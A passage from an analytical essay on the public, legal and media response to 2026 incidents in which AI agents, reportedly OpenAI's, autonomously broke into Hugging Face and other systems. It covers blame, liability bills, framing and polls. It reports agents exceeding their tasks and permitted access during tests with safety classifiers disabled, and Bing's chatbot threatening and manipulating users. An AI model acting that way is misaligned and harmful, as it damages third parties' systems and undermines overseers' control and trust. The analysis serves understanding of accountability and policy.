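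Fewer experiments have examined weapons. *Political accountability and autonomous weapons* (James Igoe Walsh, 2015) reports a survey experiment on whether autonomous weapons would let leaders escape responsibility for failed missions and civilian deaths. Participants still held political and military leaders responsible, and they also assigned some responsibility to the weapons' designers and programmers. This suggests that people can extend blame to more parties without excusing any of them.

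But an army may discipline the operator whatever the public thinks, and could easily do so after the imagined convoy attack. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which examines civilian deaths caused by teams of humans and AI, warns that individuals may take unfair blame for harm they had little chance to prevent. They may also blame themselves and suffer lasting psychological injury.

Participants in all these experiments read a short account in which the facts were settled. After a real accident, people would first have to decide whose account to believe, and the organisations involved would be trying to influence them.

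### Explanations for the 2026 break-ins

Amazon blamed the Kiro outage on an engineer's settings, which fits the crumple-zone pattern fairly well. The engineer may well have made a mistake, but someone at Amazon had also decided that a single person's settings could give an agent that much power.

Reports of Anthropic's three break-ins referred to misconfigured security tests, a phrase that gives a cause but doesn't identify who configured the tests. If a contractor set up a test, the developer could blame the contractor, which might be both true and legally useful. But that would not explain why the model attacked a real organisation once the mistake gave it the chance, or why nobody at the developer noticed. A faulty test also can't explain every case, since the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian health database was reportedly doing research at the time.

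OpenAI accepted from the start that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. It attributed their behaviour to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" (quoted by Dickinson Wright). That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't cover who should have acted on the alert in June, or who decided to restart the tests in July after agents had taken over a server.

Much of the coverage of the July breach called the agents "rogue", which can make the AI itself sound like the culprit, and no junior employee seems to have become the public face of the breach. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) discusses the worry that AI systems could become "responsibility shields", absorbing blame that belongs to people. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, put a similar complaint more bluntly at a hearing on 30 September, saying that executives call their product out of control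 and then immediately say they are not responsible for it (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

The day before that hearing, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July breach, accusing the company of breaking California's computer-access law. LASST wants a court order, not money, to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Hugging Face is not a party to the case. OpenAI called the breach a serious incident but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit".

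LASST first has to show that it has the right to sue, since its own computers weren't hacked. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the incident, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. OpenAI could reply that explaining the dangers of AI is LASST's normal work.

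It may be harder to prove that OpenAI itself committed the violation. The computer-access law mainly covers people who knowingly enter a system without permission. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI disabled safety classifiers, which block harmful hacking activity, and then failed to supervise the agents carefully. If proven, this would be good evidence of carelessness, but weaker evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew its agents were inside Hugging Face. The company says it discovered the breach a week after the attack. LASST responds that a developer cannot escape the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it".

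There seem to be no reports of a ruling in the case yet. Other plaintiffs have since made much broader claims. On 12 November a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models (CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*). Their complaint cites the executives' own warnings about catastrophe and the recent break-ins. Florida, which had sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight (Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). The Florida Attorney General's complaint also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. A judge may be reluctant to halt an industry over incidents that injured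 nobody, but the narrower order that LASST wants would mostly require OpenAI to obey existing law.

### Hawley's case for product liability

Hawley wants to treat AI agents as products, so that companies pay for the damage their agents cause. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said at the hearing. That sounds like strict liability, under which a company pays for harm its product causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, described Hawley as pushing for strict developer liability.

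The bill he announced with Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would require less than that. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the AI Agent Accountability Act would apply the main federal hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. Liability would require proof of fault in both cases.

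OpenAI would have trouble denying that it knew its agents could hack, because it was measuring their ability to do so. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI could say that testing the agents' full ability requires switching some safeguards off, and a prosecutor could reply that this made isolation and monitoring more important. Under strict liability, a court could order compensation without settling that dispute.

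Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing negligence and product-liability law might already cover some of these cases. But he warned that criminal laws often require proof of a person's intent, which fits poorly when an agent acts on its own. He urged them to consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. He also suggested amending the hacking law so that victims of an agent's cyberattack could sue its developer.

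Some lawmakers have already drafted stricter rules. A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 includes strict liability for developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). It would also bar enforcement of contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, which might include the "solely responsible" clause. The EU will apply strict product liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026, but its rules compensate individuals rather than companies, so they would do little for a victim like Hugging Face.

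### Replies to strict liability

Some opponents say that liability should fall on the person who commits the act. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares Hawley's plan to making a car manufacturer pay when robbers use one of its cars to get away. The comparison works well for misuse, where a criminal directs the system, but badly for loss of control. Nobody at OpenAI or anywhere else asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so no criminal was directing them, and car manufacturers do pay when a defective car injures someone.

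RedState also argues that heavy penalties would slow American developers in their race with China, and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) made a similar objection to Hawley's earlier bills. Liability would certainly cost developers something. How much depends on how often their systems do harm, and a simple calculation shows the intended effect. The value to a developer of a safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of an accident is

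value = reduction in yearly chance × damage × chance that the developer has to pay.

Suppose an accident would do $500 million of damage, and a safeguard would lower its chance from 2% to 1% a year. The safeguard would be worth up to $5 million a year to a developer that was certain to pay for the damage. If victims could trace only half of such accidents to the developer, it would be worth up to $2.5 million. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but victims still have to prove what caused the harm, and they may need the developer's logs to do so.

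A good incentive can also fail if the damage exceeds what the company can pay. A developer worth $10 billion can't pay for a $100 billion catastrophe, and much less damage may bankrupt a small one. Keith (2026) reported in *Panel* that experts at a panel in Washington in October discussed compulsory insurance for this reason. Their model was the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund in return for a limit on their total liability. Insurers would have to price cover for AI catastrophes with no past losses to guide them. They had almost none for nuclear accidents in 1957 either, so Congress promised government money above the private cover.

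The experiments on blame give another reason to change the rules. Awad and Levine warn that juries may be too lenient with manufacturers when a human has also made a mistake, and suggest that national safety standards might work better than case-by-case verdicts. Nguyen and colleagues propose letting a victim collect the whole award from any company or user that deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. It would then matter less if the jury had shifted the AI's share of the fault to a user with no money. The company could fairly object that it might end up paying for someone else's carelessness.

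Liability could also make companies more secretive. A developer that expects to pay for every accident it admits to has a reason not to look closely at its logs, particularly if the victim doesn't know that AI was involved. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by adding a large penalty for concealment, so that hiding an accident would cost a company much more than reporting it promptly and paying for the damage.

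## How the news media would frame it

Most people will learn about an AI accident from the news, and the amount of coverage depends only loosely on how many people the accident hurts. When a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, journalists around the world reported her death. An average of about 100 people died on American roads each day that year, and hardly any of those deaths made national news.

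### Why coverage does not follow the death toll

The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg measured a similar mismatch for natural disasters. In a 2007 study of some 5,000 disasters, they estimated that a food shortage had to kill about 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of appearing on American television news. An eruption is sudden and easy to film, while a famine develops over months.

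To learn why people fear some hazards more than others, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of them, from bicycles to nuclear reactors. Two qualities explained much of the pattern in the ratings. One is dread, which is high when people feel they can't control a hazard and think it could kill many at once. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high when a hazard is new or invisible, or when scientists don't understand it well. In 1987 Slovic reported that accidents involving hazards with both qualities tend to have the highest "signal value", meaning that people take them as a sign of worse to come. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can have much more signal value than a train crash that kills dozens, because people think they know how trains crash.

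The imagined blackout's value as a warning would depend on what journalists said had caused it. Power lines failing in the heat would be a familiar kind of accident to viewers. But if journalists reported that software had shut down two power stations and that nobody in the control room had understood why, many more viewers would wonder what else such software was running.

Paying more attention to the smaller accident can be sensible. People learn almost nothing new from another 100 road deaths, since about 100 people died the day before. They can learn a good deal about how a poorly understood system behaves from one failure, although they may also read too much into it.

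### How a small accident can have large effects

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, set out how an event that experts consider minor can end in a boycott or a new law. Slovic was one of the authors. They describe roughly the following process:

1. Information about a risk gets out, through an accident, a leaked report or perhaps an official's resignation.
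2. Scientists, companies, agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends pass it on. Each leaves out some parts and stresses others, so each can make the risk look larger or smaller.
3. The audience interprets what it hears, using rules of thumb, its own values and the opinions of people it trusts. People then decide whether to tolerate the risk or do something about it.
4. Their actions have secondary effects. Customers stop buying a product, insurers raise their prices, and regulators write stricter rules.
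5. Those effects become news themselves, which starts the process again and can spread the damage to other companies or industries.

Damage from one company's accident can spread to its competitors. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or because of bacterial contamination, rival French cheesemakers were pleased until worldwide consumption of the cheese, from every producer, fell by more than 25%. An AI company might likewise welcome a competitor's accident at first, then find that its own customers were nervous too. Secondary effects can also make the original risk worse. After the Three Mile Island accident, operators shut down and restarted nuclear reactors more often for safety checks, although those are the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

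Kasperson and colleagues expected a risk to look larger when there is a lot of information about it, when experts disagree in public, when the story is dramatic, and when it evokes powerful symbols. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 had the last three. Experts argued over whether the agents had gone rogue, the story involved an escape, and even writers trying to calm people down mentioned the Terminator. A serious risk can also look smaller than it is. In the 1980s, the public showed little interest in indoor radon or in driving without a seat belt, though both killed many people.

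The framework is easier to apply after an event than before it. The researchers who proposed it said they did not yet know whether a theory built on it could predict public reactions. They also rejected the idea that experts know the "true" risk and the public distorts it, because technical estimates leave out things people reasonably care about, such as whether they can trust the company in charge.

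### Bing in February 2023

When Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved alarmingly in public, most people treated it as a curiosity. Within days of its launch on 7 February 2023, it told one user that it would probably choose its own survival over his and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. The Verge ran the headline "Microsoft's Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar, and people love it". Time magazine objected with the headline "The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter".

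Microsoft quickly offered the technical explanation that very long conversations could confuse the model. On 17 February it limited users to five questions per conversation, and a few days later it raised the limit to six. The public therefore heard about the problem and an apparent fix in the same fortnight. In March Microsoft announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily users. The limit made strange conversations rarer, but it was no evidence of what a similar model would do if it could carry out a threat.

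Slovic's two qualities partly explain the mild reaction. The chatbot was unfamiliar, but few people dreaded it, because a user could end the conversation by closing a window. Readers may also have been unsure what the harm was. In March, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The letter named GPT-4, the OpenAI model that Bing was using, but did not mention the chatbot's threats.

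A much less powerful system had caused its owner more trouble in 2020. Shaffer Shane (2023) describes in *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* how a Twitter user posted two long images, each with Barack Obama's face at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell's at the other. Twitter's cropping software cut out Obama both times. Other users copied the test, some with characters from *The Simpsons*, and journalists put screenshots in their stories. Twitter abandoned the software and said it had been wrong to let any algorithm decide whose face people saw. Its own later tests found a bias of only about 4 percentage points in favour of white faces, so the screenshots had made a real fault look bigger than it was.

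Bing's users could also share screenshots, but the cropped pictures were easy to reproduce and seemed to show racism, which people already knew how to condemn. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the test that led to the July breach, so journalists had to rely much more on what the companies told them.

### Five ways to tell the story of the July breach

Journalists and their sources told the story of the Hugging Face breach in at least five ways, each with its own culprit and remedy.

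| Frame | Culprit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A machine went rogue | The AI | A way for officials to shut it down |
| A company ran a negligent test | OpenAI's managers | Audits, stricter containment and liability |
| Someone committed a crime | Whoever at OpenAI was responsible for the agents | Prosecution |
| Companies need better security | Weak defences | Better defences, including AI for defenders |
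| OpenAI was generating hype | OpenAI's publicists and credulous reporters | More sceptical reporting |

IBTimes UK's headline, *US Lawmakers Push AI 'Kill Switch' After Horrifying 'Rogue' ChatGPT Incident*, presents the rogue machine and its remedy together. Henrys explains in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* that the proposed law would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. Baeza Garcia (2026) covered the same bill for the Washington Examiner in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. That article's web page has a second title ending "after OpenAI hack", which attributes the hack to the company instead of the model.

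Writing in The Observer, Jamie Bartlett objected to the word "rogue", according to The Week's *Rogue AI*, a round-up of British commentary. Like Alan Woodward, he argued that the models had only done the task they were given. That reading was reasonable in July but looks weaker now that investigators have found agents putting the group ahead of their own tasks.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, treated the incident as corporate negligence. In The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026), he compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container and spilt into the community. "We would not marvel at the engineering of the new chemical," he said. OpenAI disclosed the earlier warning signs in its August report, which strengthened the case for negligence.

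Timnit Gebru wrote that she "would have thought someone would go to prison". Marcus Hutchins said that if he had committed felony hacking, his press release "would have been written by lawyers", not his marketing team. Like the nonprofit LASST, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that anyone at OpenAI knew of the break-in at the time.

According to The Week, The Economist drew a security lesson from the breach, noting that Hugging Face had a highly capable security team and that things "might have turned out much worse for a less well-resourced outfit". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in The Guardian that defenders can use the same AI skills to make systems safer. This advice is useful whoever was at fault. It also suits AI companies, because it makes the breach a reason to buy more AI, and readers may come away thinking of the attack as a hazard that no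 one is responsible for.

Thickstun was also among those who saw the announcement as marketing. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* he called it part of a campaign that began in 2019, when OpenAI said that its model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full. He argued that OpenAI openly calls its technology dangerous to imply that it is powerful and worth investing in. The breach itself was clearly not a stunt, because Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement before learning that OpenAI was involved. Thickstun's complaint is about how OpenAI presented the breach, and it is compatible with any of the other four frames. Hutchins, for example, accused OpenAI of both recklessness and self-promotion, and also compared its conduct to a felony.

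### Who chose the frame

Straight Arrow found that the national media had mostly adopted the framing in OpenAI's press release. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria, told the site that this works because "journalists are on deadline, they have to be fast". He thought talk of a rogue model let OpenAI avoid saying it had botched an experiment.

However, Hugging Face had already described the attacker as autonomous on 16 July, before OpenAI spoke. At that point it didn't know whose agents were involved and had no reason to protect OpenAI. Hindustan Times claims that "no one really cared" about this first announcement and that the story took off only after OpenAI's statement on 21 July, though this is the writer's impression, not a count of articles. If it is right, the culprit's fame attracted more coverage than the attack itself, and a similar break-in by an unknown company's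 agents might get very little.

Early accounts can also persist after the evidence no longer supports them. Three months later, Higgins (2026) complained in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that journalists had accepted an industry-led story about powerful agents and that the damage was already done. Much of the early coverage did repeat the companies' claims, but Higgins goes too far in suggesting that the agents had not really been hacking, since they broke into another company's servers. Some later corrections, such as the much higher count of agents, also made the story more alarming.

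### Does talk of rogue AI distract from other harms?

Some critics object to the whole subject of AI catastrophe. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, call the fear of AI a moral panic, sociologists' term for public outrage that far exceeds the objective harm. In a typical moral panic, respectable people condemn an outsider group, such as a youth subculture, but the paper argues that the alarm about AI comes largely from the people who sell it, because saying that a technology could destroy civilisation also makes it seem powerful and valuable. Meanwhile, the public gives less attention to exploited workers, companies' use of other people's data, the strain on power grids and the concentration of wealth. Costly safety rules might also help the largest companies by keeping smaller rivals out.

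They apply this to the July breach, arguing that talk of "rogue" agents made OpenAI's security failures look like "unpredictable behavioural quirks". They say officials should have examined the breach under ordinary cybersecurity, product safety and corporate responsibility law.

The best evidence against the claim about attention comes from experiments that the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025, in which more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more. Experiments like these can't show how editors divide their limited space or how legislators divide their limited time. A committee may well cancel a hearing on working conditions to hold one on rogue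 agents.

Luccioni and LaCroix also provide some evidence against a strong version of their own argument. They describe opposition to data centres as one of the most bipartisan issues in the November 2026 American elections, and they report strikes, copyright lawsuits and bans on new construction. This all happened in a year full of stories about rogue AI. They could answer that the protesters are confused about their target, since some of their posters show killer robots.

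Klingebiel doubts that frightening people is good marketing. He told Straight Arrow that the companies had brought the backlash on themselves, because telling people that a product is dangerous and will destroy their jobs doesn't make them like it. Even if a company gains from a warning, the warning may still be true.

Whether the reaction is a moral panic depends on what people count as the harm. The July breach injured nobody, so the reaction looks excessive if judged only by the damage. Someone who saw the breach as evidence of what more capable agents will do would compare the reaction with that larger danger, and might find it too small. The critics' narrower point, that reporters should ask who ignored the alert in June, is easier to accept, because reporters can do that and still take loss of control seriously.

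### How long the attention lasts

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American public attention to most domestic problems follows a cycle with five stages. Applied to AI agents, they would look something like this:

1. Before the problem is famous, experts worry and the public doesn't. Researchers had reported deception and attempted blackmail by AI models well before July 2026.
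2. A dramatic event causes alarm, along with confidence that someone can solve the problem quickly. Members of Congress proposed a kill switch within two days of OpenAI's announcement.
3. People realise that a solution would be expensive and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit millions. Slower AI development might mean worse products for users and lower returns for investors.
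4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, bored or unwilling to think about the subject. Usually another issue is arriving at stage two by then.
5. The problem remains, with occasional revivals of interest. New agencies and programmes set up at the peak often survive and keep working on it.

The last stage of Downs's cycle implies that a short burst of attention can have lasting results. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested Downs's idea in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* and found that government reorganisation peaked in the same period as public concern or the next one. Advocates of a new AI agency may therefore have limited time to get one.

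Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through the cycle if it hurt only a minority, resulted from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and was not, or was no longer, exciting in itself. Loss-of-control incidents have met the first two conditions so far. They are still exciting, but that could change. A second and third break-in would give journalists new stories and could make it harder to dismiss the first as a fluke. By the twentieth, people might regard break-ins by AI agents much as they regard train crashes, and see little warning in them of worse to come.

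Official proceedings can prolong attention even when nothing new has gone wrong, because they give reporters a date and someone to quote. Such proceedings revived coverage of the July breach many times. In early August, CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) still said that the model "went rogue". The investigators' reports followed on 26 August, and a lawsuit and a Senate hearing came at the end of September. These dates show that the story lasted for months, but not how prominent it was in any given week.

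New footage would probably do more than another report to keep a story in the news, which is one reason the imagined video of drones attacking medics could get coverage for longer than the blackout. Downs expected concern about pollution to fade more slowly than concern about most issues, partly because people could see and smell pollution and could blame a small group of rich companies. People could also blame such a group for AI accidents, but those accidents usually produce nothing people can see.

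Other news can end the cycle early. Eisensee and Strömberg found that a disaster during the Olympic Games needed three times as many casualties as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of receiving American relief. Attention may also move faster than it did in 1972. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reported in 2019 that a popular hashtag stayed in Twitter's top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Hashtags are a crude measure of public concern, though, and a subject that affects people's daily lives can hold their attention for much longer. *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reprints much of Downs's article, notes that in Gallup's surveys economic conditions are a constant worry while other concerns come and go. If many voters start losing their jobs to AI, or a data centre raises their electricity bills, their attention will probably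 stay on AI, though not necessarily on the danger of losing control of it.

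## What public opinion does after an AI incident

After a blackout like the imagined one, a pollster could ask people how dangerous they think AI is, how much AI will weigh in their vote, or whether they support a particular law. One answer can change without the others. One voter may be more frightened of AI but still vote based on grocery prices. Another may have always expected such a failure, so she thinks AI is as dangerous as she did before, but now she wants her senator to act. A third may support mandatory safety tests because they sound sensible, whether or not the blackout worried him.

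Americans were worried about AI and wanted rules for it well before agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), 67% expected AI to have consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control, and 68% wanted the government to regulate it for public safety. An incident can't raise numbers like these very far, but how much the issue mattered to people had much more room to grow.

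### Similar questions, different answers

Small differences in a poll's wording can change its result more than most events do. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 39% thought AI did more harm than good. Much of the gap is probably because Gallup also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose.

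Questions about human extinction vary even more. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covers a survey for Politico on 13–15 September, in which 63% of 2,064 adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction. The October figure is lower because the question set a higher bar, not because fear of extinction halved in three weeks. Only answers to the same question from the same pollster can be safely compared.

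### Before and after the breach

Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after the breach. In its telephone poll of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March, which had a margin of error of 3.3 points, 55% said AI would do more harm than good. In the poll it published on 30 September, 53% did. If the September poll had a similar margin, the true change was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. The breach therefore can't have added much to this kind of pessimism, unless something else was reducing it at the same time. But the question was about daily life, and a person can find a chatbot useful at work while fearing what a thousand agents might do to somebody's servers.

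Reuters and Ipsos asked more directly about catastrophe. In October 2026, about 62% of Americans said AI could endanger humanity, roughly the same share as in their poll of 4,446 adults on 13–18 August 2025. In May 2023, 61% answered a similar question by saying AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).

This stability may hide a change in opinion, because the question asks what "could" happen, and someone whose estimate of the danger rises from 5% to 30% would say yes both times. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people at Harvard, who answered the same questions before and after a talk and discussion in March 2026 about a book that predicts human extinction. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe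 disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority barely changed, from 93% to 96%, because nearly everyone had agreed at the start. These people had chosen to attend, so their views don't represent the public's, but a national poll could hide a shift in the same way.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a survey of 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and another of 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, with 1,241 people taking part in both. The second survey ended two days before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible, so it can't measure the reaction, but the results do show how opinion was already changing. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose by about 12 points in four months, while people's expectations of AI's effect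 on the country and their desire for more regulation showed no statistically significant change.

The decline Gallup measured probably came before the breach too. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Gallup's article doesn't give the date of its 2026 survey, but Gallup ran the earlier rounds in the spring. Other pollsters give firmer evidence that attitudes worsened before July 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll recorded an 11-point rise in pessimism between April 2025 and March 2026. Napolitan News Service (2025), which surveys registered voters, found a rapid change in the second half of 2025.

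| Question | Pollster | Earlier answer | Later answer | Does the comparison span the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | No |
| The same question | Quinnipiac | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Yes |
| AI could endanger humanity | Reuters/Ipsos | Roughly the same (August 2025) | About 62% (October 2026) | Yes |
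| AI is bad for America | Napolitan | 28% (July 2025) | 40% (December 2025) | No |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | Probably not |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | Annenberg | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) | No |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) | No |
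| Opposed to new data centres nearby | Annenberg | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) | No |

The two comparisons that span the breach show almost no change. The large changes came earlier, though there is some doubt about Gallup's. This is evidence against a big, lasting jump in general fear of AI, but fear could have jumped briefly in late July and faded by September, or some narrower belief could have changed.

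In ABC's October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI breaking into secure computer systems, more than the 65% who saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. This is unsurprising after a summer of break-ins, but without an earlier poll that asked the same question, nobody can tell how much the break-ins contributed. The same problem applies to the Minab school strike. Three weeks after it, Quinnipiac found that 51% opposed the military's use of AI to select targets and 36% supported it, but many respondents may already have held those views in January.

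The breach also doesn't seem to have made rogue agents people's main fear. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents harming humanity.

### What Americans want

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but fewer want it to stop. The poll that found this, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), conducted by YouGov with 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, also found that people wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. They may not be able to have both, because a government that slows its own companies loses some of their lead if China doesn't slow down too. Someone who supports a slowdown in a poll may then change their mind when a president describes it as surrender.

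The options a pollster offers also affect the results. Politico's survey found 48% in favour of pausing AI development to reduce the risks and 31% in favour of continuing. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while another 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would evidently prefer a slowdown if it were offered.

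Independent safety standards have much broader support. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet them "even if it slows down AI development", and only 9% were opposed. Because the question mentions a drawback, the result is better evidence of support than an answer to whether safety is important. It still doesn't show what people would give up, because slower AI development is a vague drawback, unlike a higher phone bill.

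The preference for safety also predates the breach. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of invented regulatory proposals whose features varied at random, and picked the one they preferred from each pair. They chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety of the seven countries, while the preference in China was too small to be statistically significant.

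Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, though the size of the gap depends on the question. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About three-quarters of Democrats said this, compared with about half of Republicans. Most in both parties said the government should make sure AI stays under human control. About four in ten adults trusted neither party to handle AI.

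After its first survey round, the Annenberg Public Policy Center described a "relative lack of partisan polarization on AI", though 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans in that round thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. That 24-point gap would be small for abortion or immigration, but it is large enough for politicians to use. An incident might widen it if people take their cue from whichever party's leaders react first.

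### Data centres, jobs and the November vote

AI mattered to voters in the November 2026 midterm elections mostly because of data centres. These were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). When voters picked their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, CBS News (2026) reported in its overview of the exit polls. Neither result measures how many people voted because of the danger of losing control of AI.

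Most opponents of data centres talk about water, noise or their bills rather than AI itself, although people who dislike AI are more likely to be opposed. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) surveyed 1,000 adults in August and asked them to explain their opposition in their own words. Some 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% higher utility costs. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, and one of them came close to a safety argument, wanting AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale.

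The share of opponents who worry about electricity bills is uncertain. In March, Quinnipiac read opponents a list of three possible reasons for their opposition, and 72% agreed that electricity costs were a reason. But people agree with a reason more readily than they think of it themselves. The list did not include AI safety, so the poll doesn't show how many opponents had that in mind.

The Annenberg survey gives the best reason to separate opposition to data centres from opinion about AI. Local opposition to data centres rose sharply between its two rounds, but people did not become more pessimistic about AI. That rise had largely happened before the public heard of the Hugging Face breach, so it would be a mistake to treat votes against data centres as a response to the breach.

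Fear for jobs was also widespread before July. In an Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults on 3–8 June (Ipsos, 2026), half of respondents, including 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans, feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work (The Star, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 2026). In a Fox News poll of 1,001 voters in April, 56% thought AI hurt job creation and 21% thought it helped (Balara, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 2026). People with these worries might well tell a pollster in October that AI is moving too fast, even if they had never heard of Hugging Face.

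### Why no poll isolates the breach

Any change in public opinion between the spring and autumn of 2026 has several possible causes besides the July breach. People read about layoffs, and some paid more for electricity. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and within days the company's chief executive called for slower development. Politico's survey began almost immediately afterwards. Candidates spent the autumn campaigning against data centres. OpenAI also disclosed more incidents, so by October people were reacting to a series of events rather than to the one in July. Even the July breach became public in stages over about six weeks, so no single date marks when people learned of it.

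Some of these rival causes may not be separate from the breach. If executives issued warnings because of the breach, and wouldn't have done so otherwise, then the fear those warnings caused is partly an effect of the breach. A campaigner who wants to know what a warning shot can achieve should count the reactions it sets off among powerful people, whereas a psychologist who wants to know how people respond to news of an accident should exclude them. The polls can't separate the effect of the news from the effect of those reactions.

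### A study that could

Researchers would need to be interviewing people already when the next incident happens. They could recruit a large panel, ask everyone the same questions at the start, and then randomly assign each person a week for a second interview. When an incident became public, chance alone would have determined who answered in the week before and who in the week after. Political scientists have used accidental versions of this method when an unexpected event happened partway through a survey.

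To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size d in the share who give some answer, the study needs roughly this many people in each of the two weeks:

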